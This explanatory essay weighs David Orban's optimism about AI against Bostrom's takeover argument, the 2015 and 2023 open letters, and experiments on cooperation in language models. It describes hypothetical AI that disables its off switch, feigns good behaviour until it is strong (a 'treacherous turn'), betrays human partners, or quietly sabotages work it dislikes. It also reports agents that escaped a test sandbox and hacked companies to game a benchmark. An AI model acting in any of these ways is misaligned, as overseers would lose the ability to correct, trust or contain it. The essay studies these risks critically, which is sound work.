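# David Orban's optimistic answers to warnings of AI catastrophe

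## David Orban and the warnings of 2014 and 2015

David Orban is a technology entrepreneur, investor and speaker who has argued since the 2010s that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will be good for humanity. He made the case at length in a 2015 book, *Something New: AIs and Us*, when several famous people were warning that AI could wipe humanity out. His optimism is qualified. In March 2023 he said he had signed an open letter asking for a pause on giant AI experiments. In *Ten Years Later*, a look back at the book, he conceded that its assumption about cooperative machines needed far more rigorous treatment.

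David Orban, a native of Budapest, studied physics in Milan and Padua and then went into business, according to *Who is David?*, the biography on his website. His companies include Questar, an Italian software distributor, and WideTag, which built infrastructure for connected devices. He has invested in Bitcoin since 2010. He joined the faculty of Singularity University, a Californian institution that teaches leaders about fast-improving technologies, and was president of its Italian branch. His motto is "What is the question I should be asking?"

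Orban is optimistic about AI, but he is also on the scientific advisory board of the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit that wants to help humanity survive existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The foundation tries to discourage the misuse of technologies including AI. Orban already held that post in November 2011, when Nikola Danaylov (2011) introduced a recorded interview with him in *David Orban* and called him one of his favourite "singularitarians".

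A singularitarian expects a technological singularity, a supposed point after which machine intelligence drives change too fast for people to foresee. The writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge popularised the idea in 1993. In Roland Berger's *Should we fear AI and singularity?* (2018), Vinge said he would be surprised not to see superhuman intelligence by 2030, provided it is possible at all and no catastrophe ends civilisation first. In *Radio Interview About The Technological Singularity*, given after the release of ChatGPT, Orban defined the singularity as the point where AIs can change their own nature as well as adapt to circumstances.

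Danaylov and Orban discussed humanity's chances of surviving that point, along with the anti-technology arguments of Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber". Danaylov names the topic in his written introduction but leaves the answer to the recording, so the introduction doesn't show how worried Orban was in 2011.

### Bostrom's argument

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the fullest version of the warning in his 2014 book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. The book's core argument has four steps.

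1. Superintelligence is possible. Muehlhauser and Bostrom, in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, describe the human level of intelligence as an evolutionary accident, a small base camp low on a very large mountain. A machine that can do AI research could also work on its own design, so the climb from base camp might be quick.
2. Its goals need not be ours. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Skill at reaching a goal doesn't make the goal a decent one.
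3. Most goals reward gaining resources and resisting shutdown. Bostrom's term is instrumental convergence: agents with very different goals would seek the same means. Whatever a machine is trying to do, it will usually do more of it with more computing power and more time, and less of it if somebody switches it off.
4. So an early mistake could be final. A superintelligence with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to stop people from correcting it, and probably the ability.

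His best-known illustration is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it can make a million paperclips a year for ten years and estimates a one-in-two chance that its owners will switch it off after the first year. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 million paperclips. If it disables the switch, and the effort reduces its output by half a million paperclips, it can expect 9.5 million. A machine that picks the larger number disables the switch, even if nobody programmed it to fear death. By the same arithmetic, it would build a second factory, then take the neighbours' land, and eventually use all the matter within reach, including human bodies.

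Bostrom considers the obvious fix of capping the goal, but a machine told to make exactly one million paperclips might still not stop there. A careful reasoner is never completely certain that it has counted correctly, so it has a reason to keep gathering resources to check. Testing the machine first may not help either. A weak machine with a bad goal does best by behaving well until it is strong enough to ignore its owners, a possibility Bostrom calls the treacherous turn.

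Under the orthogonality thesis, a machine can be extremely clever and still pursue a goal like making paperclips, though many people's first reaction is that it would surely see that the goal is pointless. *#10 Will ASI be Friendly or Unfriendly?*, a blog post from February 2015, illustrates the thesis with Turry, a fictional handwriting machine that becomes superintelligent but keeps its original goal of writing one short note well. On this view, a machine might understand human morality perfectly and have no motive to follow it. The task of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value is now called alignment. In *The Value Loading Problem* (2015), Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the name "value loading problem" for the central difficulty, which is getting the right goals into the machine in the first place.

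The four steps are not equally well supported. The first had fairly mainstream expert support even then. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) summarised a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists, who strongly expected machines to be able to do most human professions as well as a typical person at some time this century, but found it very hard to guess when. Matching a typical professional is a much lower bar than superintelligence, though, so the survey result covers only part of the progress needed to reach it. Timing matters less to the argument than people tend to assume. Yudkowsky pointed out that his concern about superintelligence did not mean he believed it was coming soon.

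Step 2 says only that a clever machine with alien goals could exist. How likely engineers are to build one depends on how good their methods are. Step 3 is strongest for a system that plans far ahead in pursuit of an open-ended goal, and weaker for a program that answers one question and stops. Step 4 holds only if the first seriously flawed system is powerful enough to escape correction. If many systems of similar strength develop gradually, people might catch the early errors while they still do little damage. An optimist who wants to answer Bostrom has to refute at least one step, and steps 3 and 4 look the weakest. Orban disputed step 4 in his book.

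### What Musk and Hawking said

On 3 August 2014, Elon Musk, head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and described AI as "Potentially more dangerous than nukes" (Pasick, 2014, *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*). In a second tweet, he said he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system.

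Musk's more famous remarks came on Friday 24 October 2014, at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He said that if he had to guess at "our biggest existential threat", it was probably AI. CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, a notice from the Cambridge research centre whose advisory board Musk had joined, quotes the passage at length. Musk said he was increasingly inclined to want regulatory oversight, perhaps both national and international. "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon", he said, and he compared the situation to stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon he has summoned. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over*, he added that HAL 9000, the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" next to what is possible.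 By Monday the demon remark was in the headlines, including that of Fortune's *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* (2014).

None of this is worth much as evidence. Musk offered a guess and the image of a demon, which is a bad image for the argument he had been reading because a demon is malicious and the paperclip machine is not.

The physicist Stephen Hawking warned about AI twice in 2014. In May he and three other scientists wrote in *The Independent* that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be a mistake, and "potentially our worst mistake in history". *Stephen Hawking on the risks of AI* (Payne, 2014) reproduces the article's opening. Hawking was much blunter on 2 December, when he told the BBC that the primitive AI already in use had proved very useful, but that full AI "could spell the end of the human race" (quoted in a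 University of Georgia newsletter, 2015). He argued that such a machine would redesign itself faster and faster, and that people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete.

That goes from Bostrom's first step to his last without explaining why a machine that has surpassed people would harm them. Hawking gave a reason the following year in a question-and-answer session on Reddit, which the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2015 open letter, republished as *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. A teacher complained of having "The Terminator Conversation" with every class and of seeing the press present Hawking's views as a belief in evil AI. Hawking answered that the real risk was competence rather than malice, because a system extremely good at reaching its goals is trouble if those goals differ from ours. His answer puts the orthogonality thesis in plain language and is a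 far better summary of Bostrom than the image of the demon.

### The open letter of January 2015

Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, announced the letter on 11 January. It came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The letter is surprisingly mild after the autumn's headlines. The institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) asks for more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, and states the aim: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". An attached document lists research directions, from computer security and formal methods to economics, law and philosophy. The letter does not request a halt or regulation, and it does not mention extinction. It does say that ending disease and poverty is "not unfathomable".

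The letter's requests were modest enough that people who agreed about little else could sign it. Signatories included Bostrom, Musk, Hawking, Yudkowsky, the heads of DeepMind, and Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory. Four days after the announcement, Musk promised $10 million for the kind of research the letter described, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported.

An optimist could have signed without embarrassment, and one of Orban's colleagues, Neil Jacobstein of Singularity University, is on the institute's list of prominent signatories. Orban is not on the list, but it has fewer than a hundred names out of 11,251 signatures, so his absence is very weak evidence about his views.

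### The nearest thing to a reply

A search of English and Italian web pages found no post, talk or interview from 2014 or 2015 in which Orban answers Bostrom, Musk or Hawking by name. Hungarian pages or video recordings may contain one.

One sentence does survive from 2015, in *Singolarità*, the Italian edition of Orban's book. The website Ninja Marketing (2015) quoted it in a preview that October. Orban wrote that "there is hope" (*c'è speranza*) that people, with enough resources, effort and intelligence, will be able to make strong AIs behave in a friendly way when they appear. He uses "strong" AI to mean systems that can adapt themselves to general goals, which is roughly AGI. This conditional hope is a weaker claim than his reputation suggests, and Bostrom, whose book is largely about how to meet the condition, would have little reason to object to it.

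Orban came closer to a reply in the spring of 2016, when the Italian cultural supplement *la Lettura* interviewed him. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) published the interview in English. The journalist brought up Musk and Hawking as people who fear that AI could destroy the human race, and Orban replied, "There aren't any guarantees, but I'm cautiously optimistic."

Some of what he told the paper counts against Musk's picture of the danger but not Bostrom's. He called Hollywood's power-hungry, conquering robots naive and almost childish, and predicted that real systems would be quite different from us. Bostrom agrees, and this is part of his argument, since a machine unlike us need not care about what we care about. Orban also described the AI that might explore space. He said it would want to be tiny, to exist in billions of copies so that losing a few million didn't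 matter, and to spread like a cloud through the solar system and beyond. He meant this as an attractive prospect, but someone who had just read the chapter on instrumental convergence would recognise the copying, the spreading and the indifference to loss, and would want to know what purpose the cloud served and who could recall it.

Orban argued that the desires and goals of strong AI "will depend on how we incentivize and design them" and on the moral principles inside them. He gave the example of driverless cars, which have to take a passenger to a destination within limits, such as stopping at red lights.

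Both sides accept the first half of this argument. If goals come from design, then intelligence alone doesn't supply them, which is the claim of the orthogonality thesis. The car does show that a machine can have both a goal and a limit on how it pursues it. But the engineers could write the red-light rule because they knew what a red light was and why it mattered, and they can fix the software after a failure. Bostrom worries about cases where designers lack that knowledge and can't fix the system afterwards. He imagines a superintelligence told to make people smile, which does so by paralysing their faces into a permanent grin. To prevent this, the designers would have needed to think of it beforehand, along with everything else like it.

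Orban seems to have recognised the difficulty. He told the paper that the next 20 to 30 years would be crucial, and he wanted a worldwide research programme on morality, on the scale of the Apollo moon landings. Engineers writing rules for machines could then rely on a science, as bridge builders do. He said in 2016 that people had spent centuries improving agriculture, architecture and engineering, "but we have never developed a science of ethics".

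## Would more intelligent machines choose to cooperate?

In 2016 Orban wanted people to give machines moral principles drawn from a science of ethics. His 2015 book had offered an easier solution, assuming that a mind that became intelligent enough would see the point of cooperation by itself. If that were true, Bostrom's problem would shrink as machines improved, since the most powerful ones would also be the safest.

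### AI at the scale of civilisation

Orban has reacquired the rights to *Something New: AIs and Us* and put the full text online for free in English, Italian, Spanish and Hungarian under a Creative Commons licence. In *Ten Years Later*, the post announcing the release, Orban says the book's central argument was about scale. People should understand AI at the level of civilisation rather than of an individual mind, because technology shapes what humanity is as well as supporting it. As well as automating tasks, an AI that crossed certain thresholds would change how societies coordinate, how they produce knowledge, and who or what gets to act.

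Orban's wider view is a fair corrective to the story of the paperclip machine, which is about one mind with one goal. On the larger scale, the number of systems, who runs them and whether institutions can absorb the change all matter. But one agent with enough power can still wreck a civilisation. Orban also admits that the book "largely brackets" the concentration of capital, the behaviour of big platforms and the rivalry between states. That is an odd gap in a book about civilisation, since these determine who controls the machines.

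In *Thank You*, a page on his website for the book's readers, Orban describes the singularity as the moment when AI "could take over" and says many experts consider it one of the most promising and most dangerous moments in human history. His retrospective, his interviews and the book's publicity do not describe fear of AI as misplaced or harmful.

Orban came closest to criticising fear in his preface to the Italian edition of Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer* (Apogeo's *Prefazione*, 2024). He praises Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, for giving a concrete picture of the benefits of embracing change, and calls this an important counterpoint to people who concentrate exclusively on the fears that new things provoke. He objects only to that exclusive focus, since he also commends Kurzweil for discussing the dangers of advanced AI.

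The Hungarian radio interview gives a better idea of how the book handles danger. The host recalled a passage suggesting that the dinosaurs perhaps couldn't avoid extinction because they had no telescopes. Orban said that with a telescope they would at least have seen the meteor coming. He added that nobody could guarantee an answer to every problem and that his book didn't promise one. He wanted AI research to be as open as possible, unlike the work of the alchemists, who kept their results secret. The host objected that alchemists hid their recipes because secrecy gave them an advantage, and that the stakes are now much higher. Orban replied mostly about what individuals can learn about the technology and didn't answer the objection.

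### From understanding to behaviour

The cooperation argument survives in one sentence of the retrospective. The book, Orban writes, took it for granted that "sufficiently advanced" minds would "recognize the value of cooperation, pluralism, and shared goals". He wrote that a decade later, as a criticism, so the chapters may make a better case than the summary does. Written out as an argument, it needs two premises:

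1. Advanced minds will understand the value of cooperation, pluralism and shared goals.
2. Minds that understand this will act on it.
3. So greater intelligence brings less danger.

Orban claims only that the machines would understand the value of cooperation, but his conclusion also requires that they act on that understanding. The phrase "recognize the value" makes this gap easy to miss because it can mean either knowing that cooperation is useful or caring about it. The words "sufficiently advanced" leave another gap. Even if every mind above some threshold were friendly, machines just below it might be clever enough to do terrible damage but not yet wise enough to refrain.

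Advanced minds would almost certainly understand the value of cooperation, in the sense of knowing when it benefits them. The standard model of cooperation is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate with or betray the other. As an illustration, suppose that two cooperators earn 3 points each per round, two betrayers earn 1 each, and a player who betrays a cooperator earns 5 while the victim gets nothing. In a single round, a player earns more by betraying, whatever the other player does.

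The answer changes when the game is repeated. Suppose each round has a 90% chance of leading to another, and the partner cooperates until betrayed and never again afterwards. Steady cooperation is then worth an average of 3 ÷ 0.1 = 30 points. Betrayal brings 5 points at once and 1 point in each later round, for an average of 5 + 0.9 × 1 ÷ 0.1 = 14. A machine that can do this calculation will cooperate even if it isn't kind.

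Now suppose the machine improves until it can do nearly everything its partner used to do for it. After cooperation ends, it gets 2.9 points a round instead of 1. Betrayal then brings 5 + 0.9 × 2.9 ÷ 0.1 = 31.1 points, more than the 30 from cooperating. The machine understands cooperation as well as before, but that understanding now leads it to betray its partner because it no longer needs the partner's help.

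Orban gave a good illustration of this himself in the radio interview, when he said he hoped people would live together with AI and robots and avoid the fate of horses. People replaced horses once carriages could run without them, and, he pointed out, "we actually ate them". People had worked with horses for thousands of years and were the more intelligent side.

Economists would object that a much more productive party still gains from trade, because the weaker party can do the jobs it is least bad at and free the stronger one for more valuable work. That is correct, but it assumes that the weaker party's work is worth more than its upkeep and that the stronger one can't take what it wants without trading. The first assumption stopped holding for horses, which lost their jobs when their work no longer covered the cost of feeding them.

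Pluralism has even less support from game theory. Orban told his radio host that having both Chinese and American AI was an advantage, since different worldviews would produce different answers to ethical, political and economic problems. This gives people a reason to want variety, and a superintelligence might want it for the same reason. But it could get that variety by running a thousand different simulations of its own, without leaving anyone else in charge of anything.

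Bostrom's orthogonality thesis applies to the remaining claim, that minds act on what they understand. An agent can know that people value cooperation, and use that knowledge, without sharing the value. Con artists, for example, understand trust and exploit it. Some philosophers hold that anyone who truly grasps that something is good must be at least somewhat moved by it. Orban could appeal to them, but his case that humanity is safe would then depend on a view that philosophers have long disputed.

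Orban's own statements also differ on where a machine's goals would come from. In 2016 he said that they would depend on how people design the machine. On that view, designers would have to build in cooperation. But the description of his audiobook *Something New?* (2024) says that at the singularity AIs will be able to choose their own objectives. They would have to choose by some standard, and the book's optimism depends on that standard being one people would like.

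### Goertzel's reply to Bostrom

Orban's best available defence appeared in the same year as his book, in Ben Goertzel's *Superintelligence* (2015), a long review of Bostrom's book of that name. Goertzel, who was himself trying to build AGI and described himself as "a tremendous AGI optimist", agreed with much of Bostrom's account, including that superintelligence is very likely possible and that self-improving machines are a likely route to it. He was much less persuaded that the result would be human extinction.

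He objected that the orthogonality thesis describes only what is possible in principle. He wrote that the laws of thermodynamics also allow, in principle, your head to reassemble itself into a robotic three-headed chicken with a passion for the writings of Chairman Mao, but nobody worries about that. He wanted to know which goals very intelligent minds are likely to have in practice. He found Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis similarly vague, because a "wide range" of goals could mean 90% of them or 0.01%. He compared it to a dog predicting that all future super-dogs will mainly want sex, meat and running around in fields.

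The chicken comparison is funny but unfair. Physicists can calculate that the chicken is extremely improbable, but nobody can calculate the odds of a machine with bad goals. Goertzel made the same point about the odds in general. The uncertainty doesn't justify a high probability of disaster, as he concluded, but it doesn't justify a low one either.

His stronger argument was that engineers don't pick minds at random. People will build the first AGIs, teach them and work with them, and the machines' later development will start from there. So we can infer little about the minds people will make from the fact that most possible minds would be indifferent to humans. Goertzel also thought that the problem of a machine paralysing faces to make people smile applied mainly to systems with an explicit reward to maximise. A system that absorbed human values through long contact with people might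 never interpret an instruction that way, though he acknowledged that it could learn the wrong lessons.

Goertzel's account is a serious answer to Bostrom, and it fits today's language models, which learn first from an enormous amount of human writing, better than anything that existed in 2015. But it does little to support Orban's premise, since Goertzel expects machines to turn out well because of their upbringing, not because they are more intelligent.

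Goertzel also agreed with Bostrom that a human-level AGI that started with friendly goals and could rewrite itself freely would probably end up with different ones. He argued that in a struggle between AGIs, the winners would be those willing to build the most powerful successors without caring whether the successors shared their goals. A machine's goal of cooperating would be as disposable as any other in such a contest. Goertzel didn't think such a contest very likely, but anyone who uses his argument to support Orban also has to accept this part of it.

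### What experiments have found

Goertzel suggested studying the treacherous turn in machines below human level, to find out when betrayal occurs and whether the machines' relationship with their makers matters. The results would need careful interpretation, because in Bostrom's definition, which Goertzel quotes, the weak AI cooperates "increasingly so, as it gets smarter". Behaviour that improved with intelligence would fit Orban's view and Bostrom's equally well, while behaviour that stayed the same or got worse would count against Orban.

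Most of the evidence so far comes from games. In a public goods game, each player can keep some money or pay it into a common pot, which the organiser multiplies and shares out equally. If the organiser doubles the pot and there are four players, each dollar paid in returns two dollars to the group but only fifty cents to the person who paid it. The group therefore earns the most when everyone pays in, but each player earns more by keeping their own money.

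*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) describes a test of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers had it play a single round in a group of four, 100 times for each condition, and varied how many steps of reasoning it wrote out before choosing. It cooperated much less when it reasoned step by step, and less still as the steps increased. It also cooperated less when asked to reconsider its decision. The model was the same throughout, so a difference in training can't explain the result. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that models built to reason at length also cooperated less. The researchers let players enforce the group's norms at a cost to themselves, and concluded that cooperation "is not a natural byproduct of increased model capability".

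Selfishness was an advantage in both studies, so the models may only have been playing well. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested models in a setting where they lost nothing by helping each other. For each of eight models, the researchers ran five trials in which ten copies worked together for 20 rounds. They compared each model's share of tasks completed with its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The correlation was 0.16, statistically indistinguishable from zero. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the smaller and weaker o3-mini reached 50%.

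With only eight models, the true correlation could lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8 by the usual approximation, so a strong link in Orban's favour remains possible. A low score may reflect clumsiness as well as unwillingness to cooperate. Still, the comparison between o3 and o3-mini is awkward for anyone who expects cooperation to increase with intelligence.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which compared 25 models, may be the most informative study. The models had fairly similar scores for strategic skill, but their rates of cooperation differed up to 48-fold. Four leading Anthropic models cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time, and OpenAI's two newest small models between 1.5% and 6.3%. A model's developer explained more of the variation than its size, reasoning ability or generation did. This combination of similar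 skill in games and very different dispositions is close to what the orthogonality thesis would predict at a small scale. It also supports Goertzel, since the dispositions seem to come from how each company trains its models.

Cooperation wasn't a single trait in that study, either. Models that cooperated 70% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma demanded no less than the others when they bargained over money. Orban's summary groups cooperation, pluralism and shared goals as if a mind with one would have the rest, but these models cooperated without bargaining more gently, even though the two behaviors are closely related.

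On the other side, *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared several models with people and found most of the models more cooperative. People cooperated in 56.1% of decisions when they kept the same partner and in 28.5% when partners changed, which is sensible, because a stranger can't reward you next time. Qwen, a Chinese model, cooperated in every round under both conditions. Google's Gemma dropped only from 93% to 88%. Unlike people, Microsoft's Phi cooperated more when partners changed, rising from 28% to 50%.

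An optimist can reasonably take some comfort from such generous machines, but they don't show what Orban assumed. A model that cooperates in every round regardless of its partner gives no sign of having worked out when cooperation is valuable. Its cooperation looks more like a habit from training, which further training could remove. None of these games tests the most dangerous case, in which a machine no longer needs its partner.

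The games also leave out candour. If a company asked a model to help design a weapon, the model might judge the work to be wrong, say nothing and deliberately do it badly. Something like moral understanding would have shaped its behaviour, as the book's argument requires, but the result would be concealed sabotage. To cooperate with people, a machine has to tell them when it disagrees, because otherwise they can't correct it or find out that it was right.

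### What Orban conceded

In the undated *Ten Years Later*, Orban counts ten years from 2015, so he probably wrote it in 2025 or soon after. He lists three things the book left out and puts alignment first. He writes that the assumption that advanced minds would value cooperation "requires far more rigorous treatment". He came to this view after a decade of watching human institutions with bad incentives, and algorithms that amplified the effects. He doesn't cite Bostrom or any experiment. He now calls alignment an engineering, economic and institutional problem, and no longer treats it as a property of models alone.

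Orban says he doesn't regard the gaps as failures, and describes the book as a record of what someone could work out from first principles "before the fog lifted". That is a fair excuse for another of his omissions, the lack of measurements of how AI improves with scale, because in 2015 there was little to measure. It doesn't excuse the gap on alignment, because the objection that a clever machine might understand cooperation and not care about it needs no data, and Bostrom had published it the year before Orban finished his book. Orban also concedes only that the assumption needs better support, not that it was false.

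## Why an optimist signed the 2023 pause letter

Orban voiced doubts publicly well before he wrote *Ten Years Later*. In March 2023 he announced that he had signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked for much more than the mild letter the institute had organised in 2015. It is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. It said the pause should be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies didn't act quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit.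 The letter has 31,810 signatures.

The pause would have covered very little of the industry. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that only a handful of companies could train models "more powerful than GPT-4", and that other research and existing products could carry on. Nobody knew exactly what that phrase meant, so the organisers suggested limiting the computation used in a training run. Their precedent was the 1975 Asilomar conference. Biologists had halted experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and at the conference they agreed on rules for continuing.

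The letter proposes a six-month pause, but it also says that companies should develop powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and the risks manageable. Taken literally, that is a halt with no end date. Orban didn't write those words. The institute's staff wrote the letter with advice from AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the other signatories saw it only when they were asked to sign.

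### Orban's reasons

Orban gave his reasons on 30 March in *AI Progress Can't be Stopped but Must be Managed* (2023), an 18-minute episode of his podcast *The Context*. The episode notes mention only an invitation to sign, but in the longer text on his website Orban writes that "we are one of the signatories", without explaining the plural. The evidence that he signed is his own statement, which has not been checked against the institute's full list. His statement may still be better evidence than the early list, because people maliciously added false names to that list before the official launch.

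His reasoning comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Powerful AI tools, and eventually a human-aligned AGI, would bring immense benefits.
2. Trying to stop progress, and so giving up those benefits, would be irresponsible.
3. People and organisations can adapt only so fast, and AI is changing at a "jolting" pace, his word for progress whose acceleration is itself increasing.
4. Trial and error worked for other technologies, but it fails when one error could end civilisation. "We don't have spare civilizations to deploy", he writes.
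5. So people need time to think and plan before companies build the next models, and the current pace doesn't give it to them.

Orban describes some harms as already evident: bias that nobody can properly manage, job losses that could come very fast with no help ready for the workers, pollution of the "info-sphere", and lost trust in communication and public debate. He also warns that AGI might pursue its own goals and prove uncontrollable. He says many people find those dangers theoretical or implausible. He doesn't say outright whether he agrees, but premise 4 makes sense only if he takes them seriously, because biased software would not end civilisation.

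The harms he calls evident are a weak reason for this pause, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 were already on the market and the letter would have left them there. The pause would have given a translator losing work to GPT-4 six months before its successor arrived, but limits on how employers used the existing models would have helped more.

Premise 4 is the better argument. It is close to the last step of Bostrom's argument, that an early mistake could be final, and it doesn't rely on advanced minds seeing the value of cooperation. But it supports a pause only if people use the time well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new generation of models carries a 1% chance of a disaster nobody can undo. The chance of getting safely through 50 generations is 0.99 to the 50th power, or about 61%. Waiting six months before each generation doesn't change that figure unless people use the wait to reduce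 the risk. If they halve the risk per generation, the figure rises to about 78%. Orban says little in the statement about how to use the time, apart from a closing line in favour of oversight that encourages transparency and accountability.

He also doesn't say how likely he thinks the disaster is, the question that mainly divided the letter's critics. Jim Samuel of Rutgers University thought the case for a pause unproven. In *Response to the March 2023 'Pause Giant AI Experiments'* (2023), he expressed surprise that exceptionally intelligent people had signed over "ambiguous risks". He accepted that AI could lead to future dangers, and said he might have signed if the form had allowed caveats. Wanting evidence before stopping useful work is reasonable, since otherwise anyone could demand a pause in anything, but conclusive proof of a disaster that happens only once would arrive too late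 to help.

Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign for the opposite reason. In an essay in *Time* that week, he argued that the letter asked for far too little and called for an indefinite, worldwide end to large training runs, enforced by military strikes on data centres if necessary. He and Orban agree that humanity gets no second attempt. Yudkowsky expects failure, so he considers a six-month pause nearly worthless. Orban would need a much lower estimate of the chance of failure to justify a pause of only six months, and he doesn't give one.

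### "Can't be stopped"

The title of Orban's statement claims that nobody can stop AI progress, but he never argues for this in the text. Premise 2 comes closest, but it is about what people should do, not what they can do.

The title and the signature are compatible if "stopped" means ending development with no date for restarting it. A delay only postpones the work, and managed development lets it continue under rules. The letter's main request was to delay one activity so that people could set up managed development. Someone can think a permanent halt is impossible and still think a few companies can wait until the autumn. The letter's sentence about being confident before going ahead is harder to reconcile with the title, because it gives no date.

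Whether a six-month pause is feasible also depends on why a halt would be impossible. A delay is still possible if the reason is that someone, somewhere, will eventually build AGI, but even six months is a problem if whoever stops gets overtaken. Most of the practical objections in 2023 were about this kind of competition. In Mollman's *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause* (2023), the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton objects that "the research will happen in China if it doesn't happen here", and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, calls the pause "sort of a collective action problem". Musk had signed the letter, but by June he was saying that he had never expected anyone to agree to the pause.

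The institute replied that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. That may be right, but six months may also be too short to make the next model much safer.

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, had challenged the idea of inevitability three months before the letter. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she writes that the world "barely pursues any technologies", even valuable ones. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Nuclear energy, genetically modified food and geoengineering have advanced far more slowly than they could have. Without a treaty requiring it, countries with very different cultures have almost entirely avoided human cloning and the genetic editing of babies, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes.

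Grace adds that economic pressure is often weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

These cases refute inevitability as a general law of technology. They're less convincing about AI, because few of the technologies on Grace's list offered companies such large and immediate profits, and states agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only after several had built them. Grace says she could "go either way" on whether slowing AI soon is a good idea, and she thinks people probably won't avoid AGI forever, which is compatible with the mildest reading of Orban's title. But she thinks a delay of a couple of years would be worth having, since safety research, politics and public opinion can all change in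 that time.

Her answer to the competition argument is a simple game. Two players each own 10 units, and each can build a powerful AI at a cost of 1. A player who builds alone takes everything the other has. But if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both lose everything. One player's average result is then:

| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Build** | −6 | −1 |
| **Hold back** | −10 | 0 |

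Each player's best choice is to do whatever the rival does. Two players who trust each other can both hold back, and neither gains by cheating, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma.

A 50% risk is very high, however. Grace mentions that the median AI researcher in surveys puts the chance of human extinction at 5–10%. At 10%, building alone is worth 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 11 = 7, so a player should build regardless of what the rival does. Both can safely hold back again only if extinction counts as more than eight times as bad as losing to the rival, which most people would probably say it is. Grace admits that she made up her numbers and that extinction is far worse than they imply.

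Even then, if one player builds, the other still does best by building too. Each player's main difficulty in this game is knowing what the other is doing, so it was probably more important that the pause be "public and verifiable" than that it last a particular length of time. Orban doesn't mention verification in his statement.

### After the letter

No general pause followed in 2023, which shows that even a famous open letter wasn't enough to change what the companies did. The lack of a pause is weaker evidence for inevitability than it looks, because no government imposed the moratorium that the signatories wanted as a fallback.

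In October 2025 the institute tried again with a bigger request. The Statement on Superintelligence, reproduced in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. Its supporters were a much more varied group than before. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) lists Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Steve Bannon, a former aide to Donald Trump. The statement has since reached 134,015 signatures. Hinton signed too, although he had thought the six-month pause made no sense.

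A search found no comment from Orban on the 2025 statement, and it is unknown whether he signed it. His 2023 signature is a poor guide, because he had asked for time on the understanding that development would resume. The 2025 statement describes a halt that could last indefinitely if scientists or the public stayed unconvinced. His second premise counts against an indefinite halt, although a ban that ends once its conditions are met doesn't have to mean giving up the benefits.

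By then, others were arguing more firmly than Orban that AI progress was inevitable. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) dismisses the statement as a futile attempt to "halt the march of technological progress", and also calls the proposed ban potentially dangerous. Both complaints can be true only if a ban would stop some developers and not others. If so, people can slow AI down, and the disagreement is about which developers a ban would slow.

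The first large stoppages came in 2026, after an accident. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies, all to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, afterwards expressed almost exactly Orban's third premise, saying that the company might have to pace development to give society enough time "to harden" around new capabilities.

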